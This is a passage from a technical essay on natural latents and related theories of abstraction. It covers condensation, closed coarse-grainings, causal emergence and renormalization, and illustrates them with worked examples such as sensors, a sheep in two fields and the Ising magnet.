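The theorem bounds the sum of the mediation and redundancy errors, and a comment under *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* shows why this matters. In it, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 considers a random bit and a noisy copy of it. Suppose the copy is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a stochastic latent reveals the original bit with probability one in ten and is otherwise blank. This latent removes a tenth of the mediation error and has a redundancy error of 0.047 bits. A strict latent can't mix a coarse description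 with a fine one in this way. To remove at least as much mediation error, it must have a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, ten times as much, and revealing the original bit every time gives exactly that error.

A later machine-checked proof extends the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on their number. The proof covers strict redundancy, weak redundancy and everything in between.

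### Calculating a latent nobody has guessed

So far, somebody has always proposed the latent and then checked it. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* gives a way to construct one from the probabilities alone. For each block $X_i$, draw a replacement $X_i'$ from the distribution of that block given all the others:

$$X_i' \sim P[X_i \mid \text{all the other blocks}].$$

The full set of replacements, $X'$, is the latent.

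Given three batches of 500 rolls of a biased die, the method replaces each batch by sampling a bias that fits the other two and then rolling 500 times with that bias. The new batches preserve whatever the original batches share, but have new random variation. Applied to the four single sensors, the method would return the weak natural latent (the heating and both lights) plus new random noise.

If there are at least three blocks and any good natural latent exists over them, $X'$ is nearly as good, within factors of nine and seven on the other latent's errors. Large errors for $X'$ therefore rule out a much better latent. In a numerical check, 24 instruments each measured one hidden quantity with some noise. $X'$ had a mediation error of 0.001 bits but a strict redundancy error of 2.13 bits, about the same as the hidden quantity itself. So no latent over the 24 instruments can have both errors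 below about 0.13 bits. The weak redundancy error was only 0.03 bits, because 23 instruments do almost as well as 24.

The method takes the blocks as given. Grouping the sensors differently gives a latent for that grouping, and the method does not indicate which grouping to prefer.

### Tiny mixtures

The three rules and the uniqueness theorem assume that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows how badly these results can fail when the probabilities differ slightly.

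Let $X_1$ be a random million-bit message sent down a cable, and $X_2$ the million bits that come out. If the cable works, $X_2$ is a perfect copy of $X_1$. If it's broken, $X_2$ is unrelated noise. Alice thinks there's a $2^{-50}$ chance that the cable is broken, while Bob thinks there's a $2^{-50}$ chance that it works.

Alice's natural latent is the whole message, and Bob's is a constant, since he expects the two ends to share no information. Each is natural under its owner's probabilities to within about a billionth of a bit, yet the latents differ by a million bits. The theory measures its errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the divergence between the two distributions is only about 50 bits. With a longer message and a smaller mixing probability, the gap between the latents can grow exponentially with that divergence. Small differences in prediction therefore don't always lead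 to small differences in natural latents.

Fifty bits is a large disagreement, even though it is small beside a million, because Alice and Bob each give odds of about $10^{15}$ to one against what the other believes. They could also settle it by experiment. If somebody sends a random message and the first 60 bits match, Bob should switch to odds of about a thousand to one that the cable works. If a single bit fails to match, Alice knows that the cable is broken. Once they agree about the cable, their latents agree too. This reply requires that they can run the test, which they can't do if they disagree about a situation that has never arisen.

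Resampling partly fixes the problem. Alice's resampled latent nearly always contains the message and Bob's nearly always contains noise, so the two latents still differ by about a million bits. But Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent would imply about the data. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* proves a general bound on this kind of disagreement, though the bound gets looser as the number of variables grows.

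Some readers doubted that anything needed repair, since a neuroscientist who reads one decisive paper may rightly replace a whole set of concepts, even though the paper is tiny compared with a brain. Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep "working cable" and "broken cable" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latent, rather than derive a single latent for the mixture. Alice and Bob would then have the same two latents and differ only in how much weight they gave each.

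The problem matters most when one party is slightly better at prediction than the other. One reader of Wentworth and Lorell hoped that a superintelligent AI's concepts would have to map approximately onto human ones wherever the AI predicts only a little better than people do. Wentworth and Lorell replied that the theorem isn't always robust to such a difference, but that a version of the theory based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis, doesn't have this weakness.

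## Can a whole hierarchy of latents be unique, even if no single level is?

The uniqueness theorem compares two latents over one division, so it doesn't cover how the sensor system's four natural latents relate to each other. Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025) deals with all of a system's latents at once and gives conditions under which two people who organise the same data well must end up with matching hierarchies.

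### Notebooks and tags

*Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski's review of the theory, explains it using the example of an information desk. The clerks have to answer any question on a fixed list by looking up the answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the one or more questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk then fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. The only quantity to minimize is the amount of text the clerk has to fetch.

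Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explains them separately, the clerk has to carry the explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this. One huge notebook would too, but the clerk would have to fetch all of it for even the smallest question. The clerk carries the least when each piece of information is written down once and tagged with exactly the questions that need it.

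In the mathematical version, the questions become observables and the notebooks become latents. The contribution relation records which latents have tags for which observables. I'll write $\Lambda_S$ for the latent whose set of tags is $S$. There is only one for each set, because two notebooks with the same tags can be merged. Most of these latents are usually blank. Every observable must be exactly computable from the latents that have a tag for it.

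For a query $Q$, which is any set of observables, the conditioned score is

$$\text{score}(Q) = \sum_{S \,\cap\, Q \,\neq\, \emptyset} H(\Lambda_S \mid \text{all } \Lambda_T \text{ with } T \supsetneq S).$$

The sum covers every latent with a tag in the query. Each latent contributes only the bits it adds to the latents with larger tag sets, because the clerk always fetches those too. The score can't be lower than $H(X_Q)$, the joint entropy of the observables in the query, since the clerk needs at least that many bits to answer. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every query. Eisenstat also defines a simple score, which adds up the full entropies.

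The four sensors have one. The heating bit $G$ gets tags for all four sensors, each light gets tags for the two sensors in its room, and each noise bit gets a tag for its own sensor. For a query about $X_{11}$, the clerk fetches $G$, $A_1$ and one noise bit, which makes 3 bits. For a query about both sensors in the first room, the clerk also fetches the other sensor's noise bit, which makes 4. For a query about $X_{11}$ and $X_{21}$, the clerk fetches $G$, both lights and two noise bits, which makes 5. Each total equals the joint entropy of the sensors in the query. The same is true of the other queries, because the clerk fetches only the bits that those sensors report, and fetches each bit once.

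Other ways of filing the same seven bits do worse:

| How the bits are filed | $X_{11}$ | $X_{11}, X_{12}$ | $X_{11}, X_{21}$ | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, lights and noise separately | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Each sensor's whole reading in its own notebook | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Everything in one notebook | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| A notebook for each room, both including the heating | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

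The last of these is a natural mistake for someone who thinks of the building as two separate rooms. It causes no problem until a visitor asks about both rooms and the clerk reads the heating bit twice.

Because the first filing is best for every query, it doesn't matter how often visitors ask each one. Demski points out that this makes the theory much cleaner than expected, since a score based on use would normally depend on predicting that use.

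### What two perfect condensations have in common

Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when it meets two conditions, besides the basic requirement that the latents determine the observables. First, each observable in $S$ must determine $\Lambda_S$ on its own. Second, the latents must be independent except for dependence that comes from latents with larger tag sets. In the sensor system, for example, the two lights must be independent once the heating is known. These are the redundancy and mediation conditions, applied to many latents at once.

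*Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* (2026), a follow-up to Eisenstat's work, shows that any excess in the score divides into two parts along the same lines:

$$\text{score}(Q) - H(X_Q) = D_Q + H(\text{latents fetched} \mid X_Q).$$

$D_Q$ measures the dependence between the fetched latents that the hierarchy doesn't explain, and the other term measures the information the clerk fetched that the query doesn't determine. Neither can be negative. If each sensor has its own notebook, the clerk fetches 2 bits too many for a query about both sensors in the first room, all counted in $D_Q$, because the two notebooks repeat the heating and the light. If everything is in one notebook, the clerk fetches 4 bits too many for a query about $X_{11}$, all counted in the second term, because $X_{11}$ is independent of the second room's light and the other three sensors' noise.

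Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. I'll call all of Alice's latents whose tag sets contain $S$, including the latent with tag set $S$ itself, her stack for $S$, and define Bob's the same way. Eisenstat's agreement theorem is that Alice's and Bob's stacks for $S$ are equivalent, for every $S$.

The proof can reuse the argument behind the uniqueness theorem. Any observable in $S$ determines Bob's stack for $S$, and Alice can compute that observable from her latents tagged with it. So if $S$ contains $X_1$ and $X_2$, she can compute Bob's stack from her latents tagged with $X_1$, and also from those tagged with $X_2$. These two collections are independent given the latents they share. Two independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so the shared latents, those tagged with both $X_1$ and $X_2$, determine Bob's stack. If $S$ also contains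 $X_3$, the same step narrows the collection to latents tagged with all three. Repeating this for every observable in $S$ leaves only Alice's stack for $S$, which therefore determines Bob's. The same argument with the names swapped shows that Bob's stack determines Alice's.

This makes the top latent unique on its own, since nothing is above it. Alice and Bob must both have the heating bit there, up to relabelling. One level down, their latents can differ. Alice's latent for the first room might be whether the light is on, while Bob's is whether the light matches the heating (both on or both off). Bob's condensation is just as perfect as hers. Anyone who knows the heating can convert one latent into the other, so the stacks are equivalent. But the two latents alone share no information. The heating is equally likely to be on or off, so learning that the light is on doesn't help predict whether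 it matches the heating.

Bob could also repeat the heating bit in the first room's latent. This would raise the simple score but not the conditioned score, because the clerk already has that bit from the notebook above. So the theorem fixes how many new bits each level adds, which is one for this room, but not whether "conditions in room one" should mean the light, the match, or the light and heating together.

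*A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, by Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang (2026), treats the whole stack of latents as the concept. This fits many ordinary words well. For example, the concept of a fir includes the general facts about trees, and it would be strange to use "fir" only for how firs differ from other trees. But a botanist who asks what is special about firs wants that difference, and two botanists' descriptions of it could match only when each is combined with the general facts about trees.

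### Many natural latents from one condensation

Gillen and Chiang proved several links between the two theories, including that a condensation of any set of observables gives a weak natural latent for any subset. This latent collects every latent in the condensation that has tags for at least two members of the subset. The construction gives the same weak natural latents as before, $(G, A_1, A_2)$ for all four sensors and $(G, A_1)$ when $X_{22}$ is ignored. The latent changes because ignoring a sensor can turn shared information into private information.

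The candidate for a strict natural latent is the stack of latents tagged with every member of the subset. It qualifies if the members share nothing else among themselves. For the two sensors in the first room, the stack $(G, A_1)$ is a strict natural latent. For all four sensors, the stack is just $G$, which doesn't qualify because the two sensors in each room also share a light.

The two conditions for perfect condensation also imply that, when we divide the observables into two blocks of any size, the natural latent consists of every latent with at least one tag in each block. Either block determines these latents, because any one tagged observable does. Given them, whatever is left in each block depends on latents tagged only in that block, which are independent of the latents tagged only in the other. If we split the sensors by room, only the heating has tags in both blocks, but if each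 block has sensors from both rooms, the heating and both lights do. A single condensation therefore reproduces all seven rows of the earlier table.

Conversely, any natural latent gives a simple condensation. The natural latent goes at the top, tagged for every observable, and each observable gets its own notebook. If the natural latent is approximate, the condensation's error is at most twice the latent's error. Since nothing lies above the top, the agreement theorem then implies that two natural latents over the same observables are equivalent, which makes Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness theorem a special case of the agreement theorem.

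In this sense a whole hierarchy can be unique even though a system has many natural latents. But the result doesn't determine which level a word refers to. Even if Alice and Bob have equivalent hierarchies at every level, Bob may not know whether Alice's phrase "conditions in the building" refers to the top of the hierarchy or to everything above the noise.

Gillen and Chiang also work through a less tidy example, with 36 points on a plane in four clusters. The clusters form two groups, and those within each group are fairly close together. All four have roughly the same shape, which is either round or stretched along one of two diagonals.

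One model predicts each point from all the earlier ones. It describes the full data well, but answering a query about a late point requires fetching the whole sequence before it. A second model feeds one long random vector through a neural network to produce all 36 points, so it scores well only on queries about all of them. A third model has one latent for the shape, tagged with every point; one for each group's centre, tagged with the points in that group; and one for each cluster's centre. It comes much closer to the minimum on most queries.

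It doesn't reach the minimum, because a few points don't determine the latents above them exactly. One point locates its cluster's centre fairly well but reveals almost nothing about whether the cluster is round or stretched. For such cases, Eisenstat has a more general agreement theorem. In it, Alice can use a slightly larger collection of her latents to recover one of Bob's stacks, because some of the information may be in neighbouring concepts. The remaining error depends on how far her latents depart from the independence that a perfect condensation requires.

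### Systems with no perfect condensation

Some systems have no perfect condensation. Demski traces this to negative interaction information, which arises when two variables share more information once a third is known than they did before. For example, suppose a stair light has a switch at each end, each set up or down at random, and the lamp is on exactly when the switches differ. Any two of these three variables are independent, but together they determine the third.

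No two of these observables share any information, so any latent that two of them each determine must be constant. That leaves only private notebooks, which would have to be independent in a perfect condensation. But the three notebooks contain 3 bits and the three observables have only 2 bits of joint entropy, so no perfect condensation exists.

We could accept private notebooks anyway, but a visitor who asks about all three variables would then read one more bit than necessary. Or we could drop the lamp's notebook and tag each switch's notebook with the lamp as well. Answering a query about everything then takes the minimum of 2 bits, but a query about the lamp alone also takes 2 bits, where 1 would do. Each filing is best for all queries but one. Which is better overall depends on how often people ask only about the lamp, so the forecast of use matters here after all. The second filing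 also has alternatives, because the lamp and one switch could serve as the two basic variables instead.

A more common problem is that small queries score badly. Suppose a coin's bias is equally likely to be 5, 15, 25 per cent and so on up to 95, and the coin is flipped 1,000 times. The obvious condensation puts the bias at the top. To answer a query about one flip, the clerk fetches 3.3 bits for the bias and about 0.7 for the flip itself, or about 4 bits in total, though the answer contains only 1. For a query about all 1,000 flips, the clerk fetches barely more bits than the flips contain, because the flips nearly determine the bias.

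*A Way to Think About Condensation in the Algorithmic Setting* describes the same pattern in a version of the theory that uses computer programs rather than probabilities. Its example is an image of two red squares on a black background. The ideal condensation has a string for "red square", one for each particular square, one for the background colour and a top string that combines them. Producing a single red pixel takes the top string, the general "red square" string and the string for that square, which is a lot of text for one pixel. The same three strings produce the entire square, so a query about the square scores close to the minimum. The concept of a square is therefore efficient only for queries that cover enough pixels.

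The algorithmic version also has a problem with very small observables. In a random string of bits where 70 per cent are 1s, each bit contains only 0.88 bits of information. But a separate notebook for each bit needs at least one whole bit of text, so knowing the 70 per cent figure doesn't make it any shorter. Grouping the bits makes compression possible, but then looking up one bit means fetching its whole group. As with the batches of coin flips, someone would have to choose the group size. One proposed fix is to use the top notebook to assign probabilities to the contents of the others, and to measure those contents by their improbability rather than their length.

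Eisenstat also defined a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, which allows latents like the coin's bias. There must not be too many latents, and they must be nearly independent given the latents above them. For some fixed number $k$, any query that includes more than $k$ of a latent's observables must nearly determine that latent. The coin passes if $k$ is several hundred, even though single flips score badly.

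*Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* shows that a score close to the minimum on the relevant queries implies this standard's looser conditions on recovery and independence. The converse needs the extra assumption that the query nearly determines the latents the clerk fetches for it, which fails for a query about one flip. The follow-up therefore sketches a corrected score that doesn't count latents the query has too few observables to determine.

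### Scales that are close together

Under the looser standard, Alice and Bob may no longer be able to match their latents one to one. For example, suppose one notebook has tags for observables 1 to 100 and another has tags for 1 to 99. Only observable 100 could show which notebook a piece of information belongs in, and one observable isn't enough if recovering a latent takes ten. Alice might put the information in the first notebook and Bob in the second, and both choices would work about equally well.

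To fix this, Eisenstat requires a condensation to be well-separated. This means that for any two latents with different tag sets, at least one of the sets must contain more than a certain number of observables that the other lacks. Latents private to one observable are exempt. If two almost perfect condensations are both well-separated, their latents match one to one. If only one is well-separated, the other's latents fall into groups, and each group matches one latent of the well-separated condensation. If neither is, each latent is still nearly determined by a small set of the other condensation's latents. So far Eisenstat has given these results only informally.

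Tags can distinguish latents even when their tag sets overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose there are ten dice with unknown biases, and somebody rolls every possible pair together 1,000 times, recording only the totals. Each die's bias then has tags for 9,000 totals but shares only 1,000 of them with any other die's bias, so the tags are enough to tell the biases apart.

A random walk shows what happens without such gaps. The walk starts at zero and follows 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, moving one step up for heads and one down for tails. The observables are the positions after each toss. Alice takes the position after toss 500 as her top latent. Given that position, the earlier part of the walk is independent of the later part, so she can treat them separately. She cuts the first part at toss 250 and the second at toss 750, and continues until the pieces are short. Each of her latents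 is the position at a cut, and its tags are the stretch of the walk it divides.

Bob does the same but makes his first cut at toss 400. He then cuts the later part at 700, the stretch from 400 to 700 at 550, and the stretch from 400 to 550 at 475. His tree also meets the independence condition exactly. The table gives the typical error in predicting Alice's top latent from his.

| Bob's latents used | Typical error in the position after toss 500 (steps) |
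|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| 400 | 10 |
| 400 and 700 | 8 |
| 400, 700 and 550 | 6 |
| 400, 700, 550 and 475 | 4 |

Both top latents have tags for the entire walk, so in two perfect condensations they would have to be equivalent. Here they aren't, because a position early in the walk gives little information about the position hundreds of tosses later, and neither tree is perfect. Bob can explain Alice's top latent quite accurately with a few of his own from several levels, and she can do the same for his. But if Alice had a word for her top latent, Bob would have no single concept to match it. Eisenstat asks whether few-to-one matching is the best possible in such systems, which may include magnets near their critical temperature.

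Ordinary objects can have the same difficulty. In another of Eisenstat's examples, the observables are measurements at points in a visual scene. One latent describes a tree's approximate position and orientation, and smaller latents describe its branches. The two levels stay separate only if someone can work out the tree latent without measuring a given branch. Otherwise, details of the branch could be part of the tree latent in one person's condensation and not in another's. Working out the tree latent is easy without a twig that covers 5 of the tree's 1,000 points, but much harder without a bough that covers 400, because someone who hasn't measured the bough doesn't know the tree's approximate shape.

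So condensation gives its clearest answers when the levels differ greatly in size, like a tank of gas and a molecule. When one level merges gradually into the next, two people can organise the data equally well but put the boundaries between levels in different places.

Counting observables is also a crude way to measure how much they reveal. A hundred measurements bunched on the trunk give a worse idea of the tree than a hundred spread over it. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a rule about distance, such as requiring every point of the tree to lie within a certain radius of a measured point. That suits trees better, but someone has to choose the rule, and Eisenstat would like a reason to think that the choice is nearly unique.

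### The choice of observables

The agreement theorem assumes that Alice and Bob start with the same observables. Eisenstat calls these "given variables", and Demski thinks of them as the questions someone is interested in. They needn't be directly observable, and dividing experience into variables already imposes some concepts on it. Whether a person's interests determine the level of a concept is a larger question about purposes, but in the sensor example, much depends on the list of given variables.

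If the list has one entry for each room, with both sensors' readings together, the perfect condensation has the heating at the top and one private notebook for each room. That notebook holds both the light and the noise, and nothing distinguishes the two. If the list has one entry for each sensor, the light gets its own latent, but that latent is unique only in combination with the heating, which is why Bob could use "matches the heating" instead. If the list has a separate entry for each bit of each sensor's report, the two reports of the first room's light share a latent that has no other latent above it. The light is then unique by itself, because Bob can't work out "matches the heating" from a report of the light alone and so can no longer use it.

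The building is the same in all three cases. With a finer list, Alice and Bob have to agree on more at the start, and the theorem then guarantees more.

According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory leans too far towards a single correct way to represent the world, and wants to explain what different agents have in common without assuming that such a way exists. Demski adds that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this reluctance, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents.

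Demski also doubts the retrieval model. The results assume that visitors ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and he finds both assumptions hard to justify except by the theorems they lead to. A request for the capitals of France and Germany could count as one longer question, and a library might replace fixed tags with an index that tells the clerk what to fetch. But with those changes, the best filing is trivial. The library would write the answer to every possible question in a separate notebook and the clerk would fetch only that one, so no notebook would contain anything shared.

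Shared notebooks would be worthwhile again if the library had to minimize shelf space as well as fetching. A library that minimized only space would compress everything into one block, while one that minimized only fetching would keep a separate answer for each question. Demski expects something like condensation to lie between these extremes. How much such a library would divide its information into general and specific notebooks would depend on the relative weight given to space and fetching, which the observables alone don't determine.

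## Do a system's own dynamics single out one level?

A system's natural latents depend on how someone divides it up, and neither theory discussed so far specifies which division to use. How the system changes over time might determine the choice. One proposal is that the right level of description is the one at which today's values are enough to forecast tomorrow's.

### Closed coarse-grainings

A coarse-graining is a function $f$ that maps many detailed states to one less detailed state. Let $X_t$ be the detailed state at time $t$, and let $Z_t = f(X_t)$. When the next detailed state depends only on the present one, the coarse-graining is closed if

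$$P[Z_{t+1} \mid X_t] = P[Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t].$$

In other words, the next value of $Z$ depends on its present value, and further detail doesn't help.

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Ehrenfest model, a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability $q$. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the number on the left falls by one with probability $q \times 30/40$, whichever 30 they are, so that number is closed.

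### A sheep in two fields

Many useful coarse-grainings are only nearly closed. Suppose a sheep lives in two fields, with a hedge between them that has a small gap. Each field has a near half, next to the hedge, and a far half. Every minute, the sheep has a 10 per cent chance of moving to the other half of its field. From a near half, it also has a 1 in 5,000 chance of going through the gap to the near half of the other field. The transition probabilities, with the positions in the order left far, left near, right near, right far, are

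$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.8998 & 0.0002 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.0002 & 0.8998 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the long run, the sheep spends a quarter of its time in each position. It changes halves about every ten minutes and fields about once a week.

The field isn't exactly closed, because only a sheep in a near half can cross in the next minute. But a forecast of the field one minute ahead has only 0.0015 bits of uncertainty, and knowing which half the sheep is in reduces that by 0.0001 bits.

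We can test whether the field is also a natural latent by taking the sheep's position now as one block and its position after some delay as the other. The candidate latent is the field the sheep is in now.

| Delay | Information the two positions share (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.53 | 0.53 | 0.001 |
| 10 minutes | 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
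| 1 hour | 0.95 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 1 day | 0.46 | below 0.001 | 0.54 |
| 1 week | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 0.99 |

After one minute, the sheep is usually still in the same half, which the field alone doesn't explain. The exact position is no better as a latent, because the later position leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the earlier one. From about five minutes to two hours, both of the field's errors are below 0.1 bits. After a week, the sheep's position gives almost no information about where it started, so the best latent is a constant.

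There are 15 ways to group the four positions, and closure rules out only eight of them. The other seven are closed, or so nearly closed that extra detail never changes a probability by more than 1 in 5,000. They include keeping the four positions separate, lumping them all together, and grouping them by field. Grouping them into near and far is exactly closed, because the chance of changing halves is the same in both fields. Even the grouping that puts left far with right near, and left near with right far, is nearly closed.

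Information about which field the sheep is in lasts longer than information about which half. An hour later, the sheep's position still reveals the field, but almost nothing about which half it was in. In a comment under *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a reader proposes much the same test, reasoning that since most information dissipates quickly, information that persists is evidence of an abstraction.

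### How many closed levels can one system have?

The full microstate and a constant are always closed, and there can be a great many closed coarse-grainings in between. In the Ehrenfest model, the calculation for the total number of molecules on the left also works for the number from any subset, such as the odd-numbered molecules. With 40 molecules, that gives about a trillion closed coarse-grainings, and hardly anyone would want a word for most of them.

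A closed level can also be informative without resembling any ordinary concept. One of Rosas and colleagues' examples is a ring of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s between them, and otherwise becomes 0. Whether the whole ring contains an odd number of 1s then never changes. This fact is therefore perfectly closed, but someone who sees all but one of the cells can't work it out.

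Rosas and colleagues also describe nested closed levels. In their example, a walker moves at random between the nodes of a network. The nodes form communities, with strong links within them and weak links between them. Because a link's strength depends only on whether it joins two nodes in the same community, the walker's current community is exactly closed. If there are two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, the size of the current community is also closed, because the chance of moving to a community of either size depends only on the current size. The node, the community and the community's size are three levels, and one can simulate each without the detail below it.

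Rosas and colleagues prove that a system's closed coarse-grainings form a lattice, ordered by which can be computed from which, with the microstate at one end and a constant at the other. They then reduce the number of levels by comparing the simplest machine that could generate each level's behaviour. For example, two variables that are exact copies count as one level, and a stream of pure noise counts as no more than a constant. The remaining levels still form a lattice, and Rosas and colleagues treat all of it as the system's blueprint, without choosing one level as the right one.

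Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, get a unique answer by starting from what someone chooses to observe. Suppose a farmer records only which field a sheep is in. Even when the current field is known, earlier entries help predict the next one, because a sheep that has just crossed must be near the gap, and its chance of crossing back in the next minute is 1 in 5,000 instead of the usual 1 in 10,000. If the farmer also tracks the time since the last crossing, the earlier entries no longer improve the prediction. Shalizi and Moore group together all histories that give the same forecast of the observations. They prove that the resulting states predict their own future, and that no coarser set of states predicts the observations as well.

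The method can also remove detail. For a litre of gas at ordinary temperature, pressure and energy readings taken a year apart don't help predict one another, so at that interval the method merges all of the gas's states into one.

A system's dynamics single out one set of states only for a given choice of observations. Someone who measures the density of a fluid at many points gets states for fluid flow, while someone who measures only the totals gets the states of thermodynamics. In both cases, the current state can be used to predict later states of the same kind. Shalizi and Moore conclude that there are "no preferred questions" in nature, although every question has a definite answer.

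A system's dynamics offer a way to compare levels, which is to ask what fraction of the information in the present state helps to predict the future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, specifying the energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 (87 per cent) help to predict the energy a millisecond later. For the microstate, the figure is only about 50 per cent, even over a nanosecond. But the fraction depends on the time step, which someone would still have to choose. Over a millisecond, the microstate's fraction would be close to zero.

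### Causal emergence

Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence ranks a system's levels. The first version, from 2013, scored each level by its effective information. This is the mutual information between the system's state and its next state when the first state is set at random, with every possible state equally likely. The level with the highest score counted as the causally relevant one.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, explains the idea with a system of eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. If all eight starting states are equally likely, the system ends in state 1 seven times out of eight, so the effective information is

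$$\tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{7} + \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

A coarser description groups states 1 to 7 as A and calls state 8 B. A leads to A and B leads to B, so if A and B are equally likely, the effective information is 1 bit, which is higher than for the individual states.

Aaronson objects that the two calculations use incompatible distributions. If the eight detailed states are equally likely, A has a probability of 7/8, not 1/2. The coarse level then also scores 0.54 bits, so its advantage disappears. More generally, knowing the detailed state can't make predictions worse, because anyone who knows it can work out the coarse state.

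*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's theory, also objects that the equal probabilities come from outside the system. It adds that interventions on coarse variables are ambiguous. In the sheep example, "put the sheep in the left field" doesn't specify which half of the field, and the chance of crossing in the next minute depends on which half is chosen.

Hoel (2025) replies in *Causal Emergence 2.0* that an experimenter would use equal probabilities. Someone who tests a light switch compares "up" with "down", and doesn't weight the two positions by how many atoms are involved. This is a fair account of how people test switches, but the experimenter already has the concepts "up" and "down" before the test, so the test can't be what picks them out. *A Law of Emergence* (2025) uses a different rule, which fixes the distribution of the coarse variable and makes the details as random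 as possible. It warns that a badly chosen intervention may reveal more about the intervention than about the system.

Hoel's 2025 revision uses a new score, which is higher for a level if each state has a predictable effect and different states have different effects. In one version, the score equals the effective information divided by $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of states at that level. Over one minute, the sheep's four positions have 1.53 bits of effective information and the two fields have 1.00, so the positions rank higher under the original theory. The fields rank higher under the new score, which is almost 1 for the fields and 0.76 for the positions.

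The revised theory no longer singles out one level. It measures how much each level adds to the score along a path from the finest level to coarser ones. Hoel also says that the gains no longer depend on equal probabilities, and this holds in Aaronson's example. With matching distributions, the eight-state level scores $0.54/3 = 0.18$ and the two-state level scores $0.54/1 = 0.54$. But both levels have the same 0.54 bits, and the coarse one scores higher only because it has fewer states. A critic who attributed the original result to normalization could therefore raise the same objection to this one.

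In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) apply the revised score to every possible grouping, not just those along a single path. One of their systems has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks. There are 52 ways to group them, but only five improve on all the finer groupings below them. The grouping into source, cycle and sinks adds the most. They also build systems in which only one coarse grouping adds anything. So the number of levels that matter on this measure varies by system and can be one.

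### A magnet in three conditions

The Ising model of a magnet is a large grid of arrows that point up or down. Each arrow tends to match its neighbours, but heat disrupts the matching. Suppose the temperature is known and the two blocks are patches of the grid that are far apart.

When the magnet is hot, arrows in one patch give almost no information about those in the other, so the natural latent is a constant. When it is cold, most arrows point the same way. In the exact solution for a flat grid, about 96 per cent do at 12 per cent below the critical temperature. Observing a single arrow then leaves about 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the overall direction, and observing a large patch leaves almost none. Given the direction, distant patches are nearly independent. The overall direction is therefore the natural latent, even though the same rule governs the arrows at both temperatures.

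The cold magnet also behaves like the sheep. Its states fall into two groups, mostly up and mostly down. Single arrows flip often, but if the magnet is large, its overall direction almost never changes. The overall direction is therefore a natural latent across time as well as across space.

The critical temperature lies between the hot and cold conditions. As a magnet cools towards it, islands of matching arrows grow larger, according to Quanta Magazine. At the critical temperature itself, there are islands of every size. In a flat grid at this temperature, the correlation between two arrows falls by only 44 per cent as the distance between them grows from 10 arrows to 100. In a hot magnet whose islands are about 10 arrows wide, it would fall more than a thousandfold.

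This leaves no clear gap between small details and large patterns. Two patches about as far apart as they are wide share some information, but neither determines what they share. The same is true of patches ten times larger. A summary suited to one size leaves out islands that matter at a smaller size, and no size stands out.

Physicists study such systems by renormalization. They replace each small block of arrows with a single new arrow, work out how the new arrows influence one another, and repeat. A magnet slightly above the critical temperature looks hotter after each round, while one slightly below it looks colder. At the critical temperature, the magnet looks the same after every round.

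For a flat grid, each doubling of the block width doubles the distance from the critical temperature and multiplies the effect of a weak external magnetic field by about 3.7. Physicists call these growing quantities relevant. Most other details, such as weak forces between arrows that aren't neighbours, have less and less effect as the blocks get wider, which is why different materials can change in the same way near their critical points.

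Renormalization therefore selects which quantities to keep but leaves the block size open. For the Ising model, these quantities are the average direction and the local energy, and they are the same at every scale. *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) proves that they are also the quantities to keep in order to preserve information about distant parts of the system, because their correlations fade most slowly. This criterion is close to the redundancy condition, which also keeps only what can be learned from other parts of the system.

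*Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (2017) uses the same principle as a method, choosing each block's summary to contain as much information as possible about the block's surroundings. For a one-dimensional chain of arrows, this gives the standard rule of keeping every second arrow. On a flat grid, according to *Certifying Learned Variables* (2026), a neural network rediscovered a standard rule for summarizing blocks. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018) prove in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* that if the summaries keep all the long-range information, the new arrows don't interact over a longer range than the old ones did.

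### Does the level depend on the observer?

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that a macrostate reflects what someone can measure and control. His main example was the Gibbs paradox. Suppose a wall divides a tank in two, with a different gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. Removing the wall lets the gases mix and raises the entropy by one bit per molecule, but the entropy doesn't rise if both sides contain the same gas.

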